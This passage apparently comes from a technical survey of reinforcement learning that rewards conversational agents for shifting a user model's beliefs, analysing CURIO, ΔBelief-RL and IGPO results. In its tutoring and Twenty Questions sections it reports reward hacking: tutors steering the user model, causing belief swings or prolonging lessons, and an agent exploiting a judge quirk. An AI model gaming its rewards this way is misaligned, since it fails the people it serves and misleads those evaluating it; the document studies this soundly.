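Here π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the last term is the KL divergence between the two policies. Without this term, the adviser might learn to use strange phrasing that raises its reward instead of conversing normally.

The user model only computes rewards. Once training ends, the adviser works without it and has to interpret the user's answers itself.

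### The multi-turn baseline

To find out what the belief reward adds, Wan and colleagues also trained an adviser by multi-turn RLHF, which rewards the conversation as a whole. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*. They argued that collecting preferences about single turns, as existing methods did, makes it hard to train a model to plan, so they compared complete conversations instead.

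Developers can use such comparisons to fit a reward model that scores finished conversations, then train the policy over all its turns to raise that score. They can also train the policy directly on the preferences, without a reward model. Shani and colleagues developed an algorithm for this direct training and proved that, in a simplified setting with a finite table of states, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time after accounting for the penalty for drift. Such a policy can exist even when preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score could reproduce.

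They tested the algorithm in Education Dialogue, a simulated conversation in which a teacher guides a student through a topic, and the algorithm outperformed their RLHF baselines. In another environment, which had explicit rewards, the algorithm received only preferences but matched reinforcement learning that used the rewards.

Wan and colleagues' baseline follows the first route, training across all the turns on one score given at the end. In the exercise task, the script replaces the reward model, so the baseline trains on exactly what the test measures, and errors in a learned reward cannot explain a poor result.

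### Success rates and sampling error

After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example conversations, the policy recommended the right plan in 54.0% of 200 test conversations. Reinforcement learning with the outcome reward alone raised this to 68.5%. Rewarding the rise in probability worked best, at 87.5%, and Silva reports about 84% for rewarding the fall in entropy. Success ranged from 82.0% to 87.5% across the belief rewards that use probability or entropy.

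The table adds the margin of error at 95% confidence, calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200), where p is the success rate.

| Training | Success rate | Right plans out of 200 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 54.0% | 108 | ±6.9 points |
| Outcome reward | 68.5% | 137 | ±6.4 points |
| Outcome reward and fall in entropy | about 84% | about 168 | ±5.1 points |
| Outcome reward and rise in probability | 87.5% | 175 | ±4.6 points |

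The best belief reward cut wrong recommendations from 63 to 25. Its success rate was 19 points higher than the baseline's (95% interval about 11 to 27), so luck in the test conversations is very unlikely to explain the difference. Even a success rate of 82.0% beats the baseline by 13.5 points (95% interval about 5 to 22).

The differences among the belief rewards are too small to rank them. The gap between 87.5% and 82.0% is 5.5 points, with an interval from about −1.5 to 12.5. The gap between rewarding the rise in probability and rewarding the fall in entropy is even smaller. If every adviser faced the same 200 users, comparing the advisers user by user could narrow these intervals somewhat, because a user who is hard for one adviser is probably hard for the others.

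These margins account only for chance variation in the test conversations. Results can also vary with training, since two reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can produce policies of different quality. Training each variant several times would show how much of the 19 points depends on the run.

Wan and colleagues saved copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and picked the one with the best validation score. Their split of 800 and 200 users leaves no third group for validation. If they chose among checkpoints on the same 200 users that supplied the final figures, those figures are somewhat too high, because the best of several noisy scores has usually benefited from chance. For five equally good checkpoints with a true success rate of 85% and independent errors, the best score would be about 3 points too high on average. The baseline would get a similar boost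 if they chose its checkpoint the same way, so checkpoint selection could explain little of its 19-point deficit.

### Remembered details and useful questions

During training, Wan and colleagues saw that the baseline did much better with the users it trained on than with new users. They suspect that it memorised links between superficial details and particular plans. This is easy with only 800 training users. If three irrelevant attributes can each take ten values, they form 1,000 combinations, which is more than the number of users. An adviser could learn the right plan for many of those combinations and be right about the training users without learning anything that applies to new users.

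The advisers with belief rewards generalised better. Wan and colleagues say this is because these advisers had learned how to learn about a user, by asking questions that separate one type from another. The reward's design supports this explanation. The user model does not train on the 800 users, and its instructions specify which traits matter, so an answer about an irrelevant attribute should hardly change its belief. A question about that attribute then earns almost no reward, even if the answer would help the policy recognise a particular training user.

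Even with the belief reward, the adviser can still earn the outcome reward by memorising. But the belief reward encourages it to draw out the relevant answers in conversation. A single rule then links those answers to the right plan for all 800 users, and that rule should be easier to learn than hundreds of separate cases.

### The bandit argument

The simplified conversation described earlier, in which an agent picks questions from a catalogue, comes from an appendix to Wan and colleagues' paper. They treat it as a bandit problem to explain why belief rewards should speed up learning. In the standard bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. In the version that resembles a conversation, the gambler plays several machines at once and can find the good ones much more easily if each machine's payout is visible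 than if only the total is. The machines correspond to questions, the total payout to the outcome reward and the separate payouts to belief rewards.

How much this helps depends on how the questions combine. Suppose an adviser can ask five of 20 questions per conversation, each about a different attribute in a user's profile, and succeeds only if it asks all five relevant ones. Only one of the 15,504 possible sets works, so an adviser choosing sets at random would need 15,504 conversations on average to succeed once. With a reliable reward for each question, the adviser can try all 20 in four conversations and ask the five relevant ones in the fifth.

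If each relevant question adds the same amount to the final score, the scores from 20 suitably chosen conversations give 20 equations for 20 unknown values, which is enough to identify the relevant questions. Separate rewards still reduce the number of conversations needed, but from 20 to four rather than from thousands to four.

The exercise task looks closer to the second case. The policy was already right 54% of the time before reinforcement learning, so it didn't have to go through thousands of failed conversations before its first success. Knowing even some of the relevant traits can also rule out several of the eight plans and improve the final guess.

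The bandit argument leaves out the second network, which learns to predict later rewards and also helps the baseline. Once its predictions are accurate, they rise after a useful answer, and the question that prompted the answer gets credit even without a belief reward. But this network has to learn from finished conversations which answers are useful, whereas CURIO's user model has instructions about the relevant traits from the first episode.

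The assumption that order makes no difference fails when traits matter only in combination. Suppose one plan is right if two traits match and another is right if they differ, with all combinations equally likely. The first answer leaves the probability of the right plan at 0.5, and the second raises it to 1. The second question therefore earns the whole belief reward, even though the adviser needed both answers. The first question can still get credit if training also counts later rewards.

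### What else could explain the gain

The belief reward gives the policy feedback sooner, but it also relies on a user model that already encodes which traits matter, which the baseline has to learn from successes and failures. The 19-point gain could come from the earlier feedback, from this extra information or from both.

One way to separate them would be to add up the belief rewards and give the adviser the total at the end of the conversation. The reward would still draw on the user model's knowledge, but the adviser would get no feedback on individual questions. If it still reached about 87%, the timing would matter little, but if it stayed near 68%, the timing would account for most of the improvement. Another useful control would be to give the baseline policy the five traits that matter and train it to learn how they determine the plan.

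The user model is also larger than the policy, so the policy learns from a more capable model. A developer training the strongest available model would have no stronger one to use as the user model. The strongest model might also ask sensible questions before any reinforcement learning, which would leave less for the belief reward to improve.

Wan and colleagues used different reward weights for different variants, and some adjustment is necessary because the formulas have different scales. Going from an even belief over eight plans to certainty about the right one raises its probability by 0.875, while its log probability rises and the entropy falls by log 8, or about 2.08. With equal weights, the log-probability and entropy rewards would therefore be more than twice as large as the probability reward. But when both the formula and the weight differ, either could explain a difference in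 success, which is another reason not to rank the variants.

A larger total reward also makes the penalty for drift relatively weaker. With weights of 5 and 3, the adviser's maximum reward before discounting is about 7.4, compared with 3 from the outcome reward alone. If the baseline kept the same outcome weight and penalty, the advisers with belief rewards had more freedom to drift from the starting model. Raising the baseline's outcome weight would test whether this contributed to the gain.

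Silva questions how well the method fits its stated aim of personalising a model without labelled data, since computing the rise in probability requires every training user's true type. Silva finds the entropy result encouraging because that reward needs no such label. In the exercise task, however, the script still needs the right plan to score the recommendation. The entropy result therefore shows that the *belief reward* can work without the label when the outcome reward uses it.

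That outcome reward probably also kept the adviser from exploiting the entropy reward by making the user model confident in the wrong plan. An adviser that did this and then recommended that plan would lose the outcome reward. The easiest way to make the user model confident was probably to ask about the traits named in its instructions, and truthful answers to those questions also point to the right plan. In Wan and colleagues' tutoring experiment, where the outcome reward ignores the student's type, entropy rewards did badly.

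### A related reward in health coaching

No one appears to have published an independent rerun of the exercise experiment. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses a similar reward for a different kind of adviser. Its hidden type is an "interaction archetype", which combines a person's health literacy with their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they can do what they set out to do. A small user model estimates the archetype from features of the conversation and prior information from surveys.

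The coaching agent's main reward combines scores for the user's response, the results of the software tools it calls and the user's engagement. The belief reward is a small addition in early turns, equal to the fall in entropy or zero if entropy rises:

max{0, H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁)}

As with the clipped log rise, the agent can earn more by letting its uncertainty return and then reducing it again, but limiting the reward to early turns gives it fewer chances to do this. Unlike the type in the exercise task, an archetype doesn't determine the right advice. A coach can become certain that someone has low health literacy and still explain things badly, and it would get the same belief reward as if it had explained them well.

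## A tutor rewarded for identifying the student's learning style

Wan and colleagues chose tutoring for their second experiment because in many tasks, knowing the user helps but is only part of doing the job well. An adviser that has identified the right exercise plan only has to name it, but a tutor that has found out how a student likes to learn still has to teach the whole lesson.

### An outcome reward that ignores the student's type

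The task comes from Education Dialogue, a set of simulated lessons by Shani and colleagues. Wan and colleagues used two types of student, one who learns best from stories and one who prefers hands-on activities. For each training conversation, they picked a type at random and wrote it into the simulated student's instructions. The tutor has to teach a topic, such as the circulatory system, and can discover the student's type only from what the student says.

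In the fitness task, a script checked the final recommendation against the user's type. Here the outcome reward comes from a reward model that Shani and colleagues had trained on preferences between lessons. The model is given the transcript but not the student's type. If a student who likes stories never mentions it, a hands-on lesson isn't penalized for the mismatch. If a tutor teaches everyone the same way, asking about the student's preference could even lower its reward, because the transcript would then show that the tutor ignored the answer.

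The rest of the training follows the fitness experiment. Here, though, the belief reward has to define part of the goal, because it is the only thing in the training that depends directly on the student's true type.

### Better tailored, but usually worse lessons

Wan and colleagues compared two tutors by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, a conversation from each and having it choose the better one. It judged personalization (how well the lesson fitted the student's true learning style) and conversation quality separately. A win rate of 50% means the two tutors are equally good by this measure. The baseline is a tutor trained on the outcome reward alone.

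The paper has two versions with different results. These are the win rates against the baseline in the revised version of July 2025:

| Belief reward | Personalization | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Level of probability | 92.1% | 12.7% |
| Rise in log probability | 75.9% | 54.4% |
| Rise in probability | 57.3% | 28.2% |
| Divergence between beliefs | 7.0% | 1.0% |

All three grounded rewards produced tutors that adapted to the student more than the baseline did. The divergence reward, which doesn't use the true type, produced a tutor that lost almost every comparison on both measures and adapted less than a tutor with no belief reward.

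The tutor rewarded for the level of probability lost seven in eight comparisons on quality, although that reward looks like the best one on personalization alone. Only the tutor rewarded for the rise in log probability improved personalization without an apparent loss of quality. Wan and colleagues describe this tutor's conversations as significantly better than the baseline's, but its 54.4% win rate is weak evidence for that. Most of the July percentages fit a total of 316 comparisons per pair of tutors. With that many, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the true win rate could be 50%.

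Wan and colleagues also measured how well the user model identified the student's type from the conversation so far. By the third turn, it was right more than 90% of the time with a belief reward, compared with about 70% for the baseline. The baseline beat the 50% expected from guessing mainly because some students stated their preference without being asked. If the user model is always right about students who state a preference and guesses about the rest, 70% would mean that 40% of students had stated one by the third turn, and 90% would mean that 80% had.

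This measure shows that the tutor learned to bring out the student's preference, but not that the tutor then used that preference. Because the same user model produced the rewards during training, a tutor that had merely learned to influence that model would also score well. The personalization comparisons are a better test, because the belief reward didn't depend on Gemini.

### A lesson on the circulatory system

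One conversation in the April 2025 version of the paper shows what the tutor learned to do when rewarded for the rise in log probability. The tutor introduces the circulatory system and suggests a hands-on activity. The student is unsure and mentions usually learning better through stories or games. The tutor asks how the student likes to learn, gets much the same answer, and drops the activity. For the rest of the lesson, it proposes a story about a superhero who travels through the body, and the student responds with enthusiasm until the conversation ends after seven exchanges.

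Suppose the user model starts at 0.5, gives the story type a probability of 0.9 after the student's first reply and 0.95 after the second, and then stays there. These probabilities are invented, and the rewards below leave out weights and discounting. Rewarding the rise in probability gives the tutor 0.40 for the first exchange, 0.05 for the second and nothing for the other five. Rewarding the rise in log probability gives 0.59, 0.05 and then nothing. Once the probability stops rising, the tutor can get more reward only by teaching a lesson that scores well on the outcome reward.

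The same lesson also shows how the other rewards go wrong. Wan and colleagues found three exploits, or ways for a tutor to earn more reward without helping the student more.

### Steering the user model towards one type

Suppose the tutor had ignored the student's reply and gone ahead with the hands-on activity. A polite student might have joined in, and after several turns about experiments and models, the user model might have classified the student as hands-on. Exact Bayesian updating would make this error less likely, because it treats only the student's replies as evidence and accounts for what the tutor said to prompt them. A language model that reads the whole transcript may not separate the student's replies from the tutor's prompts as carefully.

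A tutor rewarded for the fall in entropy learned to make the user model confident of one type regardless of who the student was, which Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". In one conversation, the student expressed a preference for stories, but the tutor insisted on hands-on work.

The entropy-trained tutor taught every student the same way. It won 96% of the personalization comparisons with hands-on students and 0% with students who liked stories. With equal numbers of both, the average is 48%, so the tutor appears about as adaptable as the baseline. If 80% of the students had preferred hands-on work, the average would have been 77%, slightly above the July result for the rise in log probability, and the tutor would have looked like one of the best at adapting to students.

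The table compares two tutors under three of the rewards. The first asks about the student's preference and adapts to it, and the user model's final belief in the true type is 0.95. The second always steers towards hands-on work, and the user model's final belief in the hands-on type is 0.95, whatever the student's true type.

| Reward | Asks and adapts | Steers a hands-on student | Steers a story student | Steering, average |
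|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Rise in probability | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| Rise in log probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | −2.30 | −0.83 |

Both tutors earn the same reward from the fall in entropy, so any difference in their totals comes from the outcome reward, which doesn't depend on the student's type. If the reward model scores hands-on lessons slightly higher, a tutor that steers every student towards them earns more in total. Under the grounded rewards, that tutor gains with one type of student but loses at least as much with the other. The log version penalises confident mistakes more heavily, which may be one reason it gave better results than the plain rise in probability.

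By contrast, rewarding the fall in entropy worked nearly as well as rewarding the rise in probability in the fitness task, where the outcome reward depended on the user's type. Together, the two experiments suggest that a belief reward has to use the true type when the outcome reward doesn't depend on it. Wan and colleagues go further and call a grounded reward necessary in such cases. But the tasks also differ in the number of types and in what the agent has to do, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A direct test would be to train the tutor on the fall in entropy with an outcome reward that depends on the student's type.

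The baseline tutor, which received no belief reward, also learned an exploit. It settled on a teaching style called "role-playing video", which matched neither type of student but got a misleadingly high score from the reward model. A grounded belief reward encourages the tutor to prefer the student's real style, but it doesn't fix that fault in the outcome reward.

### Causing sharp swings in belief

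A tutor rewarded for the divergence between successive beliefs can earn more by reversing the user model's belief than by making it more accurate. In the superhero lesson, it might tell stories for a few turns, switch to experiments until the user model assigns a high probability to a hands-on student, and then switch back. Moving the belief from 0.5 to 0.95 in one type earns 0.49, while moving it from there to 0.95 in the other type earns 2.65, and the tutor can earn that again by moving the belief back.

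Wan and colleagues observed that this reward led the tutor to cause these sharp swings. The swings fit the tutor's poor results, since a lesson that keeps changing style suits neither type of student and is hard to follow. They also explain how a reward for learning about the student could leave the tutor less personalized than the baseline. The three differenced rewards remove the incentive to cause swings, because their gains and losses cancel over a full swing.

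### Prolonging the conversation

A reward for the level of probability is grounded, so a tutor can't gain by convincing the user model of the wrong type. But it rewards the tutor at every turn for a belief that is already correct. In the superhero lesson, the seven exchanges would earn 3.10, compared with 0.45 from a reward for the rise in probability, and every further exchange would add 0.45. In the April version, Wan and colleagues gave the belief reward a weight of 9 in all the tutoring runs, so each extra turn was worth about 4 points before discounting.

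As training went on, the tutor's conversations grew longer, and fewer of them finished within the turn limit. This didn't happen with a tutor trained on the rise in log probability. In one conversation, the long-winded tutor starts well by asking how the student learns best. The student likes stories and games, and the tutor then proposes one idea after another about magical bookworms that have their own powers and travel through tales.

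This helps explain why the same tutor did so well on personalization and so badly on quality. It identifies the student's type at once and offers story after story, which suits the student's stated preference, but it has little incentive to finish a lesson.

The next table sums up which exploits can raise the total belief reward, apart from small effects of discounting.

| Belief reward | Steering to one type | Swings in belief | Prolonging |
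|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability or its logarithm | No | No | No |
| Level of probability | No | No | Yes |
| Fall in entropy | Yes | No | No |
| Level of certainty | Yes | No | Yes |
| Divergence between beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the swings continue |

To prevent all three exploits, the reward must use the true type, which prevents steering, and be based on changes in a score of the belief, which prevents the other two.

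Preventing the exploits doesn't guarantee a good lesson. Rewarding the rise in probability prevents all three as well as rewarding the rise in its logarithm does, but the tutor trained on plain probability won only 28.2% of the quality comparisons. The size of the reward doesn't explain this. With the equal weights of the April version, the log form gives more belief reward for the same discovery, and the tutor trained on it still had higher quality. The log form's heavier penalties for confident mistakes may have helped, or the two training runs may have differed by luck.

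### What Gemini's judgements can show

Wan and colleagues point out that the preference data behind the outcome reward came from the same prompt that Gemini later used to judge quality. The baseline therefore trained only on an approximation of the quality test, plus the usual penalty for drift. The other tutors trained on the same approximation but were also trained toward a second aim, which makes it more impressive that the log version at least matched the baseline on quality.

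It also limits what quality means here. If the prompt favours certain habits, such as long or cheerful explanations, the reward model will have learned to favour them and the baseline to produce them. A tutor could then lose to the baseline because it teaches worse or because it has fewer of these habits. The prolonged conversations are bad by any standard, but a win rate of about 40% is harder to interpret.

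The choice of checkpoints somewhat favoured the belief rewards. In the April version, Wan and colleagues first picked the checkpoints with the highest belief rewards, then kept the one with the best conversation quality. The tutor trained on the level of probability lost heavily on quality even though they had chosen its checkpoint partly for quality. The same selection makes the log form's narrow win less convincing.

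The personalization result has a different weakness, which is that the baseline had little reason to adapt and so was easy to beat. A more demanding comparison would use a tutor whose outcome reward depended on the student's type but which received no belief reward. In the fitness task the baseline had such an outcome reward, and the belief reward still added 19 points. Without that control in the tutoring task, the gain could come entirely from using information about each student's preferred style in training, and rewarding the tutor turn by turn might add nothing.

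With only two types, the tutor can also identify the student's type by asking one direct question. In the April version, the tutor trained on the rise in probability began asking about the student's preference in its first turn after about 10,000 of 50,000 training steps. A developer might get the same behaviour by adding one sentence to the tutor's instructions. The belief reward should be more useful when no single question reveals the type, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well when users can't easily put their type into words.

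### Two versions of the results

Wan and colleagues first released the paper in April 2025 and revised it in July. The win rates against the baseline changed a great deal for two of the three grounded rewards.

| Belief reward | Personalization, April | Personalization, July | Quality, April | Quality, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of probability | 63% | 92.1% | 40.5% | 12.7% |
| Rise in log probability | 74% | 75.9% | 57.5% | 54.4% |
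| Rise in probability | 75.25% | 57.3% | 40.25% | 28.2% |

In April the rise in probability had the highest win rate on personalization, and in July it had the lowest of the three. The April percentages are all consistent with 400 comparisons per pair, and July had 316. With those numbers, chance variation between samples of conversations would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 points, but the two win rates differed by 18. New training runs, different checkpoints or changes to the judge's instructions could each have caused the difference. Wan and colleagues give no win rates in their abstract in the conference proceedings. They write that the method maintains conversation quality, which is true of only one of the three grounded rewards in either version.

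The scores changed too much between the two versions to rank the grounded rewards firmly on personalization. In both versions, all three grounded rewards beat the baseline on personalization, while the level of probability and the rise in probability lost on quality. The log reward was the most stable, with changes of about 2 and 3 points. Its quality score in April was 57.5%, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the results from both versions make a real loss of quality unlikely.

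A win over the baseline doesn't mean that the student learned anything. In the superhero lesson, which Wan and colleagues present as an example of the better reward, the tutor never explains how blood circulates. Several of its turns break off mid-sentence, and it keeps announcing a story about the heart without telling one. The simulated student still expects to remember the lesson for a long time. A short quiz on the circulatory system before and after the conversation would measure learning, which neither of Gemini's comparisons does, but it would need students who didn't already know the answers.

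## Question-asking agents rewarded by their own change in belief

Wan and colleagues use a separate user model in both of their experiments. Auzina and colleagues instead take the belief from the same model that asks the questions, in a method called ΔBelief-RL that they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained the model on Twenty Questions, where it has 20 yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, and then tested it on other tasks, including one about personal preferences.

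### The policy as its own user model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so developers can measure how likely it is to produce a particular word without asking it to write anything. They feed it the transcript followed by the word and multiply the probabilities of the word's tokens. If the secret is "honeycrisp", and the policy gives the first token a probability of 0.02 and the second 0.5, its belief in the word is 0.01. Auzina and colleagues measure this belief before and after each exchange. If an exchange raises it from 0.01 to 0.04, the log rise is log 4, or about 1.39.

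This needs no list of possible answers. But it measures belief less exactly than the fitness task, where the probabilities of eight plans sum to 1, because the policy spreads its probability over every possible text, including synonyms and misspellings. If the secret is "couch", a policy that puts nearly all its probability on words for that object may still put most of it on "sofa". Much of this error cancels in the rise in log probability, because a synonym that takes the same share of the object's probability before and after the exchange lowers the probability of "couch" by the same factor both times.

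Before training anything, Auzina and colleagues checked whether these readings track progress in the game. The probability of the secret word rose faster in games that the model went on to win. The model also won more often when they had it propose eight questions at a time and kept the one that raised this probability most. The second result is better evidence that the signal is useful, because the selection changes which questions the model asks. But this method can't be used in real play, because picking the best question requires knowing the secret word. The selection also leaks some of the answer, because the chosen question is likely to already point towards the word.

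### Credit for one question at a time

With u* now standing for the secret word, the reward for turn t is

rₜ = (game score) + 0.1 × max(log bₜ₊₁(u*) − log bₜ(u*), 0) − (penalties)

A win has a weight of 2. Each turn costs 0.05, a repeated question 1 and an invalid one 5. The policy plays several games with the same word, and training applies GRPO separately at each turn:

Âᵢ,ₜ = (rᵢ,ₜ − mean at turn t) / (standard deviation at turn t)

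The table works this out for the third turn of four invented games, with a score of 0 for a loss.

| Game | Result | Log rise on turn 3 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Won | 3 | 2.25 | +1.14 |
| B | Won | 0 | 1.95 | +0.84 |
| C | Lost | 3 | 0.25 | −0.84 |
| D | Lost | −2 | −0.05 | −1.14 |

Game C contained as informative a question as game A, but training still makes that question less likely because the agent lost. The belief reward only reduces the penalty. It matters much more when the agent loses all four games. If the log rises are then 3, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, so the best question gets strong credit. An outcome reward alone would give none of the questions credit. Groups with no wins are common early in training. The smaller model won 10% of its games at the start, and an agent with that win rate would lose all eight games in a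 group of eight about 43% of the time if every word were equally hard.

### Results on Twenty Questions

Auzina and colleagues started from 10,000 common English nouns and removed unsuitable ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, then played 32 games with each remaining word, and the researchers dropped the words it never guessed. This left 4,678 words, of which they kept 487 for testing. They trained two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate 562 of Gemini's shortest winning games, then trained it further through play on 1,000 words of medium difficulty. A larger Qwen3 model, the judge, answered the questions and decided when the agent had found the word.

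| Model and training | Games won | Words guessed at least once in eight games |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, imitation only | 10.0% | 32.0% |
| 1.7B, outcome reward | 16.5% | 45.7% |
| 1.7B, outcome and belief rewards | 24.8% | 53.1% |
| 4B, imitation only | 13.3% | 36.9% |
| 4B, outcome reward | 24.4% | 59.1% |
| 4B, outcome and belief rewards | 35.7% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no training on the game | 14.4% | 47.3% |

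The belief reward added 8 points for the smaller model and 11 for the larger one, enough for the smaller model to match the larger one trained on outcomes alone. The reported standard deviations of 1 to 2 points are too small to explain these gaps, although they don't show how much a second training run would differ. The outcome-trained agents also had the penalties for wasted turns, but they got one advantage for the whole game instead of one per turn, so the comparison changes two things. Without a belief reward, however, the turns of a game would have nearly identical rewards, so the belief reward probably accounts for most of the gain.

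As the last column shows, the best agent failed to guess a third of the words in any of its eight tries. If every word were equally hard, an agent that wins 35.7% of its games would guess 97% of them at least once.

Part of the 4B agent's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2, a model more than a hundred times larger, comes from a quirk of the judge, which ends the game as soon as any question mentions the secret word. For example, "Is it a vegetable, such as a carrot, onion or potato?" wins if the word is "potato". Auzina and colleagues acknowledge that their agent learned to ask such questions, which test a category and several guesses at once. A model that had only read the instructions would have had less reason to ask them. The outcome-trained agents practised with the same judge, so the quirk explains less of the agent's lead over them.

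The agent's questions were often inefficient. In one published game where the secret word was "honeycrisp", the 4B agent learned on its tenth question that the secret was an apple, pear or orange. It then spent five questions on bananas, grapes, pineapples and other fruit it had already ruled out. It won on question 19 by listing honeycrisp among three kinds of apple. This persistence may help explain why extra turns helped so much. When Auzina and colleagues allowed 50 questions instead of 20, the 4B agent's lead over its outcome-trained counterpart grew to 26 points, although neither had trained on games that long.

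### How much weight to give the belief reward

The log rise in a single turn ranged from about −22 to 24. With a weight of 0.1, the largest rise adds 2.4 to the reward, slightly more than a win. With a weight of 0.5, it would add 12, six times as much as a win. Training collapsed at weights of 0.5 and above. A weight of 0.05 was stable but gave a lower validation score than 0.1.

Negative values caused trouble because of the same range. Auzina and colleagues tried leaving the log change unchanged, squashing it into a fixed range with the tanh function, and measuring it with a lagged copy of the policy. All three trained noticeably worse than clipping at zero. In the first and third versions, large falls in belief produced penalties that outweighed the outcome reward, while tanh shrank the differences between good questions and very good ones. A fourth version discarded negative changes, as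 clipping does, but rescaled the rest, and it did almost as well as clipping. Ignoring falls in belief seems to matter most.

Clipping breaks the shaping guarantee and also rewards unjustified confidence. Suppose two words are equally likely, and the agent's phrasing leads the policy to put 0.9 on one of them without any evidence. Half the time that word is right, and the log probability of the correct word rises by 0.59. Otherwise it falls by 1.61. The average change is −0.51, so the plain log reward discourages the jump. Clipping replaces the fall with zero, which raises the average reward to +0.29. The outcome reward should limit the damage in Twenty Questions, where a wrong hunch wastes turns.

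Among the terms added for stability, the fixed penalty per turn had the largest effect on training. This is odd, because a penalty that is the same for every game at a given turn cancels out when training subtracts the mean. It can only affect training if it differs between games, for example because it depends on their length.

### From secret words to personal preferences

Auzina and colleagues tested the trained agents on four new tasks without further training. The table gives the percentage-point difference in success rate between the belief-trained and outcome-trained agents on the three tasks with a clear success or failure.

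| Task | Scenarios | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the user's home city | 185 | +3.6 | +12.6 |
| Find the fault behind a customer's complaint | 200 | +5.1 | +11.1 |
| Identify the culprit in a murder mystery | 50 | +24.5 | +28.5 |

All three still have a single hidden answer that the agent must name. The fourth, User Personalization, comes closer to learning a user's type. It uses the STaR-GATE dataset, in which a simulated user with a detailed persona makes a vague request, such as for a good dinner recipe. The agent asks three questions and then writes an answer of 100 to 150 words. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the user and also grades the answer from 1 to 10 on how well it fits the user's background and request. Auzina and colleagues generated 1,000 new personas for the test and fixed a bug in the original code that leaked context into the prompts.

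They report gains of up to 15% over existing methods. If the outcome-trained agent averaged 5 points, a 15% relative gain would add 0.75 points. On the grader's scale, 4 to 6 means moderate alignment with the user and 7 to 9 means good alignment, so that gain could leave an answer in the same band.

It is also unclear what the agent learned from the belief reward that helped here. In one published example, Keshav, a secretive taxidermist in Mumbai, wants help with a budget. The belief-trained agent asks about his income and expenses, his financial goals and how much he can save each month. The outcome-trained agent asks whether his goal is long-term, whether it concerns retirement and whether it concerns insurance. These yes-or-no questions are a habit from Twenty Questions and are poorly suited to helping someone with a budget. The belief-trained agent may have learned to look for information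 more effectively, or it may simply have kept more of the original model's ability to ask open questions. A comparison with the original Qwen3 models would help to separate these explanations, but the reported comparison includes only the imitation-trained and outcome-trained agents.

Keshav's example doesn't clearly favour the agent that asks better questions, either. The belief-trained agent's advice is sensible but would suit almost any self-employed person. The outcome-trained agent notices that he wants discretion and recommends a paper ledger, though it also tells him to avoid bank accounts. A grader looking for a fit with his persona might prefer this answer, but an accountant would prefer the belief-trained agent's.

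A secret word resembles a user type in the ways the reward formula requires: it stays fixed throughout the conversation, the replies depend on it, and the simulator has access to it. But finding the word wins the game, whereas an assistant that has worked out what Keshav is like still has to write him a good budget. A judge can say whether a honeycrisp is a fruit, while users may not know their own preferences or may change their minds as they talk. A preference profile also has no standard wording, so a policy could infer Keshav's preferences accurately and still give a tiny probability to the exact sentences a developer used to describe them.

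### Search agents and the single correct answer

The idea of rewarding an agent for its own rising confidence in a known answer came from work on web search. In *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer factual questions by running several searches. Their method, IGPO, rewards each search by the change in the average log probability the policy assigns to the correct answer's tokens. Training treats this reward as fixed, so it can make useful searches more likely but doesn't directly push the policy to memorise the answer.

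Unlike Auzina and colleagues, Wang and colleagues keep negative changes and credit each search with its own reward plus all later ones. Without discounting, the raw rewards telescope, so each search gets credit for the net change from that point through the last search. But they first subtract the group's average gain from every reward, so the total falls by that average for each search. Suppose the average gain is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. An agent whose log probability rises by 2 in total gets 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 if it needs two searches, and 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0 if it needs four. If searches lowered the belief on average, the same subtraction would favour longer runs.

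They tested the agents on seven sets of questions and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the reference answer. These are the averages:

| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Belief only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

As in Twenty Questions, the belief reward helped a good deal, and here it helped the smaller model more. Wang and colleagues argue that agents don't exploit the belief reward, because it succeeds on its own. A simpler explanation is that the two rewards measure nearly the same thing, since a policy that gives the correct answer a high probability will usually give that answer. In Wan and colleagues' tutoring task, identifying the student's learning style was distinct from teaching well, and the choice of belief reward greatly affected lesson quality.

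Rewarding only one answer can penalize good searches when several answers are correct. One training question asked who wrote *Childhood*, a title that more than one author has used. The agent found Nathalie Sarraute, a valid answer but not the one in the dataset, and received a reward of −0.81 for the search. An outcome reward would also have marked her name as wrong, but the belief reward penalized the search itself. IGPO did worse than outcome-only training on about 3.6% of test questions, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to ambiguous questions.

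Questions about people are ambiguous in this way much more often than questions about books. Many recipes would suit the same person, and many descriptions of that person would be accurate. Auzina and colleagues concede that using a single reference may narrow what an agent learns to produce, and that the reference's probability may be a poor measure of belief in more subjective tasks. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) avoids depending on one wording by counting the units of information a question draws out, up to a cap per turn. It then adds the average result of several sampled continuations of the conversation, so a question also gets credit for what it makes possible later. Developers still have to decide which units count, but the user can reveal them in any order and wording.

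### Which model should measure the change

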